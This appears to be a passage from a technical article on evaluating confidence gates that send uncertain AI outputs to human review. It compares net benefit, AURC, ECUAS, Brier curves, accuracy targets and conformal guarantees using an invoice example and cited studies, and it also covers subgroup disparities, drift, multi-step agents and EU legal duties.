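After an audit finds five errors in 200 invoices, the same method gives an expected loss of about $37 per 1,000 invoices. Auditing another 200 would cost about $500 after subtracting the value of correcting the errors it found. Even if that audit removed all doubt, the company would have to process more than 13,000 invoices to recover the cost. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* extends the method to samples of a given size, which leave some doubt.

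A study can also be planned around the decision it has to support. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Riley and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the sample size by the probability that the study will identify the best policy, or by the value of the information it will provide. In their case study, the value-of-information method required considerably fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely.

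## How does net benefit compare with other ways of judging a gate?

To calculate net benefit, a company has to decide how much an error costs compared with a review. Most other ways of judging a gate don't require this decision. Some average the gate's performance over many cutoffs or many cost ratios. Others favor the gate that needs the fewest reviews to reach an error rate the company accepts. Both can rank highest a gate that is the wrong choice given a particular company's costs.

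### Risk–coverage curves

Coverage is the share of outputs that a gate accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the cutoff moves. In the invoice example, the risk is 2.5% when the gate accepts the 800 most confident invoices and rises to 10% when it accepts all 1,000.

The area under this curve, called AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.033 for the original invoice system and 0.100 for the uniform system, which assigns every invoice a 10% chance of error. AURC therefore shows that the uniform system's scores are useless, which expected calibration error can't do.

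AURC depends only on the order of the scores and on which outputs are wrong. Replacing the original system's scores of 6% and 1% with the true error rates of 40% and 2.5% would leave its AURC at 0.033, even though the new scores save $1,000 more when an error costs $25.

AURC also gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that no company would choose. Suppose a rival system also gets 100 invoices wrong. It assigns a 20% chance of error to 500 invoices, which include all 100 errors, and 0% to the other 500. Its AURC is 0.031, slightly better than the original system's 0.033. Reviewing the rival's 500 invoices catches 20 more errors than reviewing the original system's 200 doubtful ones, but it takes 300 more reviews. The extra reviews cost $1,500, so they pay off only if an error costs more than $75.

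A system can also have a low AURC because it makes few mistakes, rather than because it flags them well. In *READY or Not* (2026), Scale AI researchers Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues report that across 16 AI agents that audited patient records, the correlation with accuracy was −0.80 for AURC and −0.12 for AUROC.

Net benefit can favor the more expensive system when systems differ in accuracy, because it measures the improvement over accepting all of a system's own outputs. A system with more errors therefore has more to gain from a gate. Suppose a system gets 200 invoices wrong, and its gate escalates 300, including 160 of the errors. Its net benefit is 0.153, about twice the original gate's 0.074, but its reviews and remaining errors cost $5,500, compared with $3,000 for the original. A company choosing between systems with different error rates should compare total costs.

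### Averaging over many review costs

Estienne and colleagues designed ECUAS, a family of metrics that measures total cost without fixing the cost of a review. They set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a review at γ, so γ equals the review threshold c/L. The gate escalates an output when its stated error probability u is above γ. An escalated output costs γ, an accepted error costs 1 and an accepted correct answer costs nothing.

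ECUAS then averages this cost over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. If n is 1, every review cost from 0 to 1 counts equally. If n is 0, lower review costs get more weight, so thresholds from 1% to 10% count as much as those from 10% to 100%. As n grows, the metric approaches the plain error rate. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer could do serious harm.

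For questions with a very large number of possible answers, the average for n = 0 works out to

$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ u + \ln(1/u) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

ECUAS gives a wrong answer a penalty of about 1.2 if its stated error probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. A system gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of error, so ECUAS rewards calibration as well as ranking.

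In their main comparison, Estienne and colleagues checked the answers to 455 trivia questions by hand. They got confidence scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in several ways, including asking the model for a probability and multiplying its token probabilities.

| Metric (lower is better) | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.108 | 0.119 |
| AURC | 0.024 | 0.025 |
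| ECUAS, n = 0 | 0.462 | 0.272 |
| ECUAS, n = 1 | 0.188 | 0.182 |
| ECUAS, n = 128 | 0.109 | 0.120 |

The two methods have almost equal AURC. With n = 0, token probabilities are much better because the model sometimes stated very high confidence in wrong answers. With n = 128, stated confidence is better because it came with slightly fewer errors. Choosing n is therefore a less direct way to choose which prices matter than naming a price.

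ECUAS is meant for users who will compare the stated probability with their costs. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit someone who plans to tune the cutoff on past cases and doesn't need the scores to be probabilities.

### Brier curves

A Brier curve plots the loss from a gate's mistakes at each review threshold, where a decision curve plots its net benefit. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, worked out how the two are related. In the terms of a gate, the loss at threshold t is

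$$\text{Brier loss} = 2\left[(1-t)\,\frac{FN}{n} + t\,\frac{FP}{n}\right]$$

where FN is the number of wrong outputs accepted, FP the number of correct outputs escalated and n the number of all outputs. Net benefit follows directly:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{base error rate} - \frac{\text{Brier loss}}{2(1-t)}$$

At a 5% threshold, the invoice gate accepts 20 wrong outputs and escalates 120 correct ones, so its Brier loss is 0.05. The formula gives a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.05/1.9 = 0.0737, as before. Gates that handle the same outputs at the same threshold have the same base error rate, so the one with the lowest Brier loss always has the highest net benefit.

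The curves differ when comparing thresholds. Millard and Flach point out that equal differences in Brier loss represent equal differences in value across thresholds, which isn't true of net benefit. For a gate, this property of Brier loss holds if the cost of an error is fixed and the cost of a review varies. The gate then costs more than a perfect one by half the Brier loss times the cost of an error, which is $2.50 per invoice for the invoices.

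The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated error probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. Like ECUAS, the Brier score averages over many trade-offs between reviews and missed errors. For questions with very many possible answers, ECUAS with n = 1 equals the error rate plus the Brier score.

The table compares these scores, calculated here for four systems that each get 100 of the 1,000 invoices wrong. The savings apply when each gate's cutoff is set from the costs.

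| Stated error probability | AURC | Brier score | ECUAS, n = 0 | Saved if an error costs $100 | Saved if an error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.330 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 6% for 200, 1% for 800 | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.337 | $7,000 | $0 |
| 40% for 200, 2.5% for 800 | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.247 | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| 20% for 500, 0% for 500 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.261 | $7,500 | $2,500 |

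The last system has the best AURC and is the best choice when an error costs $100. When an error costs $50, the best choice is the third system, which has the best Brier score and ECUAS. The uniform system also does slightly better than the original on those two scores, although the original saves $2,000 more when an error costs $100. The original is better than the uniform system only at thresholds between 2.5% and 6%. The company's 5% threshold is in that range, but both scores also average over thresholds on either side of the range, where the uniform system does better.

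Averages like these are reasonable for a developer whose model will go to many users with unknown costs. A company that knows its costs even roughly should look at the relevant part of the curve instead. Millard and Flach suggest adding a line to the decision curve that shows the net benefit of the best possible cutoff at each threshold. The gap between this line and the gate's own curve is the net benefit the company could gain by recalibrating.

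### Setting a target for final accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues' framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), asks how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a required level of reliability. If the gate escalates a share q of cases, u is the error rate among the cases it accepts and h is the share of escalated cases that are right after review, then

$$\text{reliability} = (1-q)(1-u) + qh$$

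READY picks the cutoff that reaches the target at the lowest review cost. If every review costs the same, that is the cutoff with the fewest reviews. READY needs a figure for reviewer accuracy but not for the harm an error causes.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. One type of audit checks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the medical standard, and gives a verdict with a stated confidence. The four possible verdicts are yes, no, missing evidence, and ambiguous evidence.

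The target was 76% reliability. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's cutoff on half of the cases, aiming for 81% to allow for chance variation, then tested the same cutoffs on the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of its confidence interval was at least 76%. Nobody reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify.

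| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Minimum reviewer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |

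Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the pair mentioned earlier, differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. GPT-5.4 needed more reviews because its confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's gate was also more reliable, so it is the better choice however heavily errors are weighted.

The choice between MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.7-Plus depends on how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one error. Qwen ranked its errors better, but with the cutoffs available, it needed 28 more reviews per 100 cases than MiniMax to meet the target. Under READY, MiniMax would be chosen, because a target gives no credit for accuracy beyond the required level. But Qwen's gate leaves 6.5 fewer errors per 100 cases, so it is the better choice if preventing an error is worth more than about 4.3 reviews.

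Requiring the lower bound to be above the target is stricter than choosing the policy with the highest estimated net benefit. GLM-5.2's estimate was above the target, but it failed because its lower bound was not. No reviewer could have made it pass, because people would have reviewed only 10.9% of its cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of the frozen cutoffs qualified with the 5-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

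Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only by sending every case to a person. It used only five confidence values, and no cutoff between them was good enough. The assumed reviewer accuracy also limits the results. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the accepted cases are less accurate than that, no gate can exceed 90% accuracy overall.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

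A good result on a test set may be partly luck, so some researchers build gates with a mathematical guarantee. Most use conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. It uses past cases with known answers to decide which answers to include. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as new cases are like the past ones. A gate can accept the output when the set contains exactly one answer and escalate it otherwise.

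Even if standard conformal prediction guarantees that 90% of all sets contain the right answer, the error rate among the accepted outputs can be above 10%. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) describes StratCP, a method that instead limits the expected share of errors among the patients a clinic acts on. One test set that limit at 5% for finding brain tumors with an IDH gene mutation. StratCP was wrong for 4.6% of the patients it selected, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction.

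CARE, a system from researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, limits the error rate of all final decisions, including those that people make. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Careful Judge* that this rate stays within the chosen tolerance at every step, even as the system learns from its reviewers. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right. CARE uses each reviewer's answer to correct the AI's predictions and confidence on similar cases, so it has less need to escalate them later.

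Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on driving collisions, hate speech, robot safety and workplace hazards. It needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods they compared it with. On workplace hazard videos with a 5% tolerance, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, while a conformal gate that didn't learn sent 57.1%. The "human" answers were the datasets' reference labels, so the savings would be smaller with reviewers who make mistakes.

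A limit on the error rate across all final decisions is looser than the same limit on accepted outputs alone, because reviewed cases count as correct. If a gate escalates 57.1% of cases, up to 11.7% of the outputs it accepts can be wrong while the overall error rate stays at 5%. If it escalates 21.7%, up to 6.4% of accepted outputs can be wrong. A company that cares about errors in unreviewed cases should ask for a limit on the error rate in those cases.

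An overall guarantee can also hide failures on rare but costly cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports tests of conformal methods on 15 datasets, including credit card fraud and truck breakdowns. With a 90% target, the standard method's prediction sets contained the right answer for only 30.5% of rare cases on average. For truck breakdowns, the figure fell below 1% with some models. The method still met its overall target because it did well on the many ordinary cases. Setting a separate target for each class raised the average for rare cases to 92.2%.

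Singh and colleagues then added prices: 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed rare case and a variable amount for a review. They derive the highest review cost at which a conformal gate still beats an automatic system with a cost-adjusted cutoff:

$$\text{break-even review cost} = \frac{\text{error losses without review} - \text{error losses with the gate}}{\text{share of cases reviewed}}$$

They report that at a review cost of 0.5, their gate cost 0.313 per case and the automatic system 0.510. But their averages over all the datasets and models suggest a much less favorable result. On average, the automatic system costs 0.340 and the gate 0.021, but the gate's figure appears to leave out the reviews, since the gate sends 71.9% of cases to a person. If so, the formula gives a break-even review cost of (0.340 − 0.021)/0.719, or 0.44. At a review cost of 0.5, the gate would cost about 0.38,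 so a gate can meet its error guarantee and still cost more than the automatic system.

### The strictest targets

A hospital might want an AI system to clear a mammogram without a radiologist only if it is almost never wrong when it does. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such rules called SA-ROC. The hospital sets two targets, one for the share of "cancer" verdicts that must be right and one for the share of "no cancer" verdicts. The method finds the range of scores that meets each target, and mammograms with scores between the two ranges go to a radiologist.

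Kim and colleagues compared two FDA-cleared mammography systems on 1,000 past cases. The first ranked cases by cancer risk better, with an area under the curve of 0.928 versus 0.882 for the second. It also left fewer cases for radiologists when the targets were below 95%. But when the hospital would accept no missed cancers, the second system could clear 290 cases and the first only 167.

The reversal happened because the strictest target depends on a single case. At that target, a system can clear only the mammograms that score below its lowest-scoring cancer, so one cancer with a very low score can rule out most of the automation. The area under the curve averages over all pairs of cases, so one such cancer barely changes it.

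For the same reason, the result could easily change with more data, since another thousand cases might include a cancer that the second system scores even lower. Even with no cancers among the 290 cleared cases, the true rate of cancer among such cases could be about 1%, before allowing for Kim and colleagues' choice of the cutoff on the same data. About 40% of the cases were cancers, far more than in ordinary screening, and the share of "no cancer" verdicts that are right depends on how common cancer is.

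In terms of net benefit, refusing to accept any missed cancer means giving one unlimited weight relative to a review. With any finite weight, a hospital would accept a small risk of a missed cancer to save enough reviews, and the first system might then be the better choice. Kim and colleagues' method can also work from weights, but they describe the targets as "non-negotiable constraints".

SA-ROC measures the AI's reliability but not the radiologist's. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models the two together. In one of its examples, letting an AI system settle some mammograms gave better results than radiologists working alone but worse results than the AI alone, because the AI was much more accurate. Meeting a strict target for the automated cases therefore doesn't show that human review improves decisions on the others.

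### What price does a target imply?

Like a cutoff, a target for accuracy implies a limit on what preventing an error is worth. If the next output in line for review has a true error probability r, reviewing it costs c and prevents r errors on average, so preventing one error costs c/r. An organization that stops before reviewing this output because it has met its target has in effect decided that preventing an error is worth no more than c/r.

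In the invoice example, reviewing the 200 doubtful invoices costs $5/0.40, or $12.50, per error prevented. Reviewing the other 800 costs $5/0.025, or $200, per error prevented. The table, calculated here for a bookkeeper who makes no mistakes, shows what several targets imply. When a target requires reviewing only part of a group, the bookkeeper picks invoices from that group at random.

| Target for final accuracy | Reviews needed | Implied price of an error | Saved if an error costs $100 |
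|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 125 | $12.50 | $4,375 |
| 98% | 200 | $12.50 to $200 | $7,000 |
| 99% | 600 | $200 | $6,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | $200 or more | $5,000 |

If an error costs $100, a 98% target gives the same gate as net benefit. Raising the target to 99% would make the company spend $2,000 on reviews to prevent $1,000 of losses.

When reviewers make mistakes, an accuracy target can imply an absurdly high price per error. If the bookkeeper corrects 80% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct categories, reviewing the 200 invoices gives a final accuracy of 96.16%, and reviewing all 1,000 gives 96.2%. The extra 800 reviews cost $4,000 and remove a net 0.4 errors, so a target of 96.2% implies a price of $10,000 per error.

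READY's published figures allow a rough version of the same check. Assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time on every case, Sonnet 5's gate does better than both simple policies only if an error is as bad as doing between about 2 and 16 extra reviews. For GPT-5.4, the range is about 4 to 8. A wrong clinical audit could easily be worse than 16 extra reviews, in which case a hospital would do better to review every case, even though both systems qualified.

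Organizations still have good reasons to state a target error rate. A hospital may be unable to agree on a price for a missed cancer, or unwilling to publish one, but its doctors may all accept a limit of one in a thousand. A regulator or customer can check an error rate by auditing a sample, without knowing what a review costs. A limit also keeps managers from accepting more errors whenever reviewers become more expensive. The Zitnik Lab argues that clinics need explicit error budgets because errors can concentrate among the patients a clinic acts on, even when average accuracy is high.

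The drawback is that the same target can imply different prices for different systems. To reach 98% with the uniform invoice system, the bookkeeper has to review 800 randomly chosen invoices, at a cost of $50 per error prevented. If an error costs $100, the company should also review the other 200. With the original system, it should stop at 98%. An organization that prefers a target should therefore calculate the implied price for each system it considers, and recalculate it whenever the AI or the cost of a review changes.

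## When does an average net benefit mislead?

Net benefit is an average over past cases. A gate with a high average can still let through a ruinous error or work badly for one group of people, and the average may not hold when the cases change. Some reasons for human review are also unrelated to how many errors it catches.

### Rare and severe errors

Suppose the company in the invoice example handles 100,000 invoices a year, and one of its 10,000 wrong categories leads to a $1 million tax penalty. The average cost of an error doubles from $100 to about $200, so the review threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%, which is also the error rate among the invoices the gate accepts. On average, the gate is then no better than reviewing everything, although it would save $200,000 a year compared with reviewing everything if every error cost $100.

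Even the corrected average leaves out a lot, because the result depends on whether the gate escalates the severe error. The table shows the yearly cost of reviews and errors if the bookkeeper makes no mistakes.

| Location of the $1 million error | Gate | Review all | Review none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 20,000 escalated invoices | $300,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Among the 80,000 accepted invoices | $1.3 million | $500,000 | $2 million |

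A test probably won't reveal such an error. A loss that happens once in 100,000 cases has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, and the company would need to test about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Managers need to ask their accountants what the worst plausible error is.

If they can tell which invoices could lead to the penalty, they can set a separate threshold for them. Suppose only 1,000 large invoices carry this risk. The penalty then adds an average of $1,000 to the expected cost of accepting each one, so a $5 review is worthwhile however confident the system is. If the gate would otherwise accept 800 of them, reviewing those costs an extra $4,000 a year. For all other invoices, an error still costs $100 and the threshold is still 5%.

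Sometimes nothing distinguishes the dangerous cases in advance. The READY framework of Chatrath and colleagues lets an organization add a limit on tail risk, such as a limit on Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst outcomes. If the severe error is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 cases, the gate accepts it in one year out of five. The gate and "review all" both cost $500,000 a year on average, but in the worst 5% of years the gate costs $1.3 million. A company that couldn't survive such a year should review everything.

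Reviewing everything doesn't remove the risk if reviewers make mistakes. A bookkeeper who misses one error in five would miss the severe error in 20% of years, compared with 36% under the gate. Insurance or a second approval for large invoices might then help more than a lower threshold. Tail limits also require an estimate of how often a disaster happens, which is largely a guess if one has never happened.

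### Groups that bear more of the errors

Suppose 100 of the 800 accepted invoices come from small suppliers, and these contain 12 of the 20 accepted errors. The error rate among accepted invoices is 12% for small suppliers and about 1% for everyone else. The gate still saves $7,000 overall, but small suppliers suffer most of the mistakes. In this case, the company also loses money by accepting their invoices without review, since reviewing all 100 would cost $500 and prevent $1,200 of losses.

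Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five collections of photos, X-rays and texts. As they raised the confidence cutoff, accepted outputs became more accurate on average, but the least accurate group improved less than the others or got worse. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting the half of cases where the model was least confident raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. At a review threshold of 10%, a company should accept the remaining outputs for the second-worst group, where 5% are wrong, and review them for the worst group, where 25% are wrong.

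The models had learned shortcuts. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been treated yet. Shortcuts produce confident errors, which a gate accepts. When Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on the worst group, a higher cutoff improved accuracy in every group, but this training requires data labeled by group.

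A gate can also fail in the situations where the AI is most accurate. In the driving tests of Zhang and colleagues, a gate with a fixed cutoff had a final error rate of 3.2%, or about 4% without the cases that people labeled in advance, both under the limit of 5%. But on separate test cases, it exceeded the limit in two of six kinds of situation. In both, the AI had predicted no collision course, and its error rate before review was among the lowest of the six. The AI was probably so confident there that the gate accepted most of its mistakes. Their system, CARE, which adapts its cutoff to the situation, stayed below 5% in all six.

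Escalation can be a burden too. A loan applicant sent to manual review may wait longer, and the decision may depend on which officer gets the file. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that groups with sparse credit histories will often get more uncertain predictions and therefore more manual reviews. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that abstaining at low confidence can particularly affect small subgroups, and that researchers miss this effect when they compare only broad groups.

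However, unequal escalation rates don't prove that a gate is unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer math questions. The models abstained at nearly the same rate for every gender group (19% to 22%), but more often for older students (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%), most likely because older students get harder questions.

The best remedy is to calculate net benefit separately for each group, but this takes more data. Each group needs an audit of at least 72 accepted invoices to rule out a 5% error rate, so ten groups require 720. Separate cutoffs can also send more cases to review. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set cutoffs by topic and difficulty. On one science test, two of three models stayed within the error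 limit for every group in all 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 fewer questions per 100 than with a single cutoff. In a gate, each of those questions would need a review.

Adding up the groups' results can also mislead because net benefit counts every catch equally, although a catch may be worth more in one group than in another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, using the example of SCORE2, a European heart risk calculator used to choose patients for cholesterol treatment.

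| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of SCORE2 minus treating everyone, per 1,000 | −1.60 | 3.45 |
| Reduction in heart and stroke events from treatment | 28% | 15% |
| Difference weighted by that reduction | −0.45 | 0.52 |

With equal numbers of men and women, SCORE2 has the higher net benefit overall, and its net benefit is still slightly higher after the weighting. If treatment reduced women's risk by 12% instead of 15%, treating everyone would be better than using SCORE2, but SCORE2 would still have the higher pooled net benefit. Wang and colleagues chose the 3% risk threshold to produce this conflict, so the example isn't medical advice. A company can avoid the problem by converting each group's net benefit to money before adding the amounts.

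Wang and colleagues also report a 2017 argument by Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg that analysts should start with the whole population because groups often have too little data. That is reasonable when group estimates are imprecise. If the same policy is best in every group, differences in the value of a catch can't change the overall result.

When reviewers have limited time, more reviews for one group mean fewer for another. The trade-off may be small, though. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, modeled lung cancer screening with enough scans for 3% of people. They compared ways of dividing the scans between the most deprived fifth of the population and everyone else. Among the efficient choices, overall benefit varied by only 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while the benefit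 to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. (One unit is the difference between a healthy person and an untreated patient.)

They also note that "treat none" has a net benefit of zero in every group, even if one group has far more disease. For a gate, comparing the total loss per case from reviews and remaining errors avoids this problem. How much overall benefit to give up for a more equal result is a moral choice that the calculation can't settle.

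### Changes after launch

A new mix of cases can make a gate worse than reviewing everything, even if nobody changes the AI or the cutoff. In the invoice example, small suppliers send 12.5% of the accepted invoices. If that share rose above about 36%, more than 5% of accepted invoices would be wrong, and the company should review every invoice. In the experiments by Salem and colleagues, a change in the mix of questions made a single cutoff exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

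New conditions can also make the predictions themselves worse, as happened when Yu and colleagues moved their river model to other stations. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 model that had a positive net benefit at most thresholds on earlier patients. Later, without updates, its net benefit was negative over a wide range of thresholds, while that of updated versions tended to be positive.

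Updating the AI can invalidate an old estimate. A new model may be more accurate overall but make different errors with high confidence, so the company can't assume the old cutoff still works.

Some warning signs take no extra work to collect. The invoice gate normally escalates about 200 of every 1,000 invoices, so a count below 175 or above 225 suggests that something has changed. But confident errors don't increase the number of escalations, so the company still needs random audits, and small audits take a long time to produce a precise estimate. Suppose the bookkeeper checks 50 accepted invoices a month and finds 13 errors in four months. The estimated error rate is 6.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 11%, so the true rate could still be below 5%.

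The company should make a fresh estimate of net benefit after any of these events:

- a new model version, prompt or method of scoring confidence
- a new type of input or a large shift in the mix of cases
- a change in review costs, error costs, reviewers or their workload
- a clear change in how many outputs the gate escalates or how many of those are wrong
- an audit that puts the error rate among accepted outputs above the review threshold

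Reviewing every invoice in the meantime is a cheap precaution. If nothing has changed, it costs $2,000 more per 1,000 invoices than using the gate.

### Agents that act in many steps

If people review only an AI's finished work, a company can test a new cutoff on saved results, because the review doesn't affect what the AI did beforehand. Chatrath and colleagues could do this with their clinical audits. They explain that this method doesn't work when a review partway through a task changes what the AI does next. The company then has to run the task again or simulate it.

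Suppose an agent assigns a category to an invoice and then pays the supplier. In one saved run, it chose the wrong category and nobody checked. With a stricter cutoff, the bookkeeper would have corrected the category before the payment, but the saved run can't show whether the agent would then have finished the job correctly or made a new mistake, as the clinical systems that Chen and colleagues tested often did after a correction. Saved runs can show how many tasks a stricter cutoff would interrupt and where it would first interrupt them, but not how those tasks would have ended.

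A company can instead randomly assign different cutoffs to new runs, using a test environment if mistakes would be dangerous, and compare the total cost of reviews and errors per run. Simulated reviewers are cheaper, but the accuracy of the results depends on the assumptions about how reviewers and agents respond to each other.

The company should count costs per run, not per step, because small risks add up. If each of ten steps has an independent 1% chance of error, a gate with a 5% threshold sends none of them to review, but the run has a 9.6% chance of containing an error. If an error costs $100, it is worth paying $5 for one review that can check the entire run.

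Some actions can't be undone, so the timing of a review affects its value. Suppose a wrong payment loses $100, and the company can recover only $20 after the money has left. Before the payment, a $5 review is worth its cost if the chance of error is above 5%. Afterward, the review can save at most $20, so the threshold rises to 25%. Reviews should therefore come before irreversible actions, even if this interrupts the agent more often. The possible loss from an action such as deleting customer records may be so hard to estimate that requiring approval every time is simpler.

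### What the law requires

The law can require human oversight even when its net benefit is negative. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including many in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices.

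These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For Annex I systems, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page gives a start date of August 2, 2028. Coding invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the company in the example has no duty under this article.

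Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. Its fourth paragraph requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation and stay aware of automation bias. This appears to allow a confidence gate. But overseers who see only escalated outputs can't monitor the rest, so an organization would probably also need random audits. Developers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after launch, and according to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission must publish guidance on this by September 2, 2027.

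The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in law enforcement, migration and border control. Where this rule applies, a gate can't accept a match without review, however high the system's confidence or the cost of the reviews.

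As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025, so organizations should check the current wording.

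If a gate accepts a model's refusal of a loan, no person has taken part in the decision, and Article 22 is likely to apply. It has no exception for a low chance of error or for the cost of a review. Having a reviewer approve every refusal without examining it would probably not satisfy the law either.

Sending cases to people can create legal risks. Sargeant and colleagues analyzed systems in which a person makes every decision but doesn't see the AI's prediction when it is uncertain. They argue that withholding predictions more often for some groups could be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010. They think showing every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones is legally safer, though they don't know whether flags would improve decisions. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients less accurately when they saw predictions that were usually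 wrong, so showing every prediction could lead to more mistakes.

An organization can treat legal duties as fixed requirements and use net benefit to decide which of the remaining outputs to review. It can also use net benefit to calculate what a duty costs. Reviewing 100 of the accepted invoices would cost $500 and prevent an average of $250 in losses, so a duty to review them would cost the company an average of $250. That figure might help lawmakers decide whether the duty is worth having, but the company would still have to obey it.

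### Review as a form of accountability

Net benefit treats the review of a correct output as a waste of money. But a person refused a loan may want someone to listen to them, explain the decision and take responsibility for it, even if the refusal was correct. Suppose each review has a value v apart from any error it corrects. If reviewers never err, subtracting that value from the review cost c lowers the threshold from c/L to

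$$\frac{c - v}{L}$$

For the invoices, a value of $3 lowers the threshold from 5% to 2%. Any value above $2.50 makes reviewing everything better than the gate.

Many people who value accountability would object to putting a price on it. They might say that a person has a right to a human decision, and that a company shouldn't be able to deny that right by showing that reviews are expensive. A right to appeal partly meets this objection and costs less, because reviewers hear only the cases that people contest. But it mainly helps people who know they can appeal and have time to do it.

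Review before a decision takes effect doesn't depend on people knowing their rights, but it provides little accountability if the reviewer is too rushed to disagree with the AI. An organization that justifies its reviews by the accountability they provide should check that reviewers have the authority to overturn outputs, use that authority, and can explain their decisions to the people affected.
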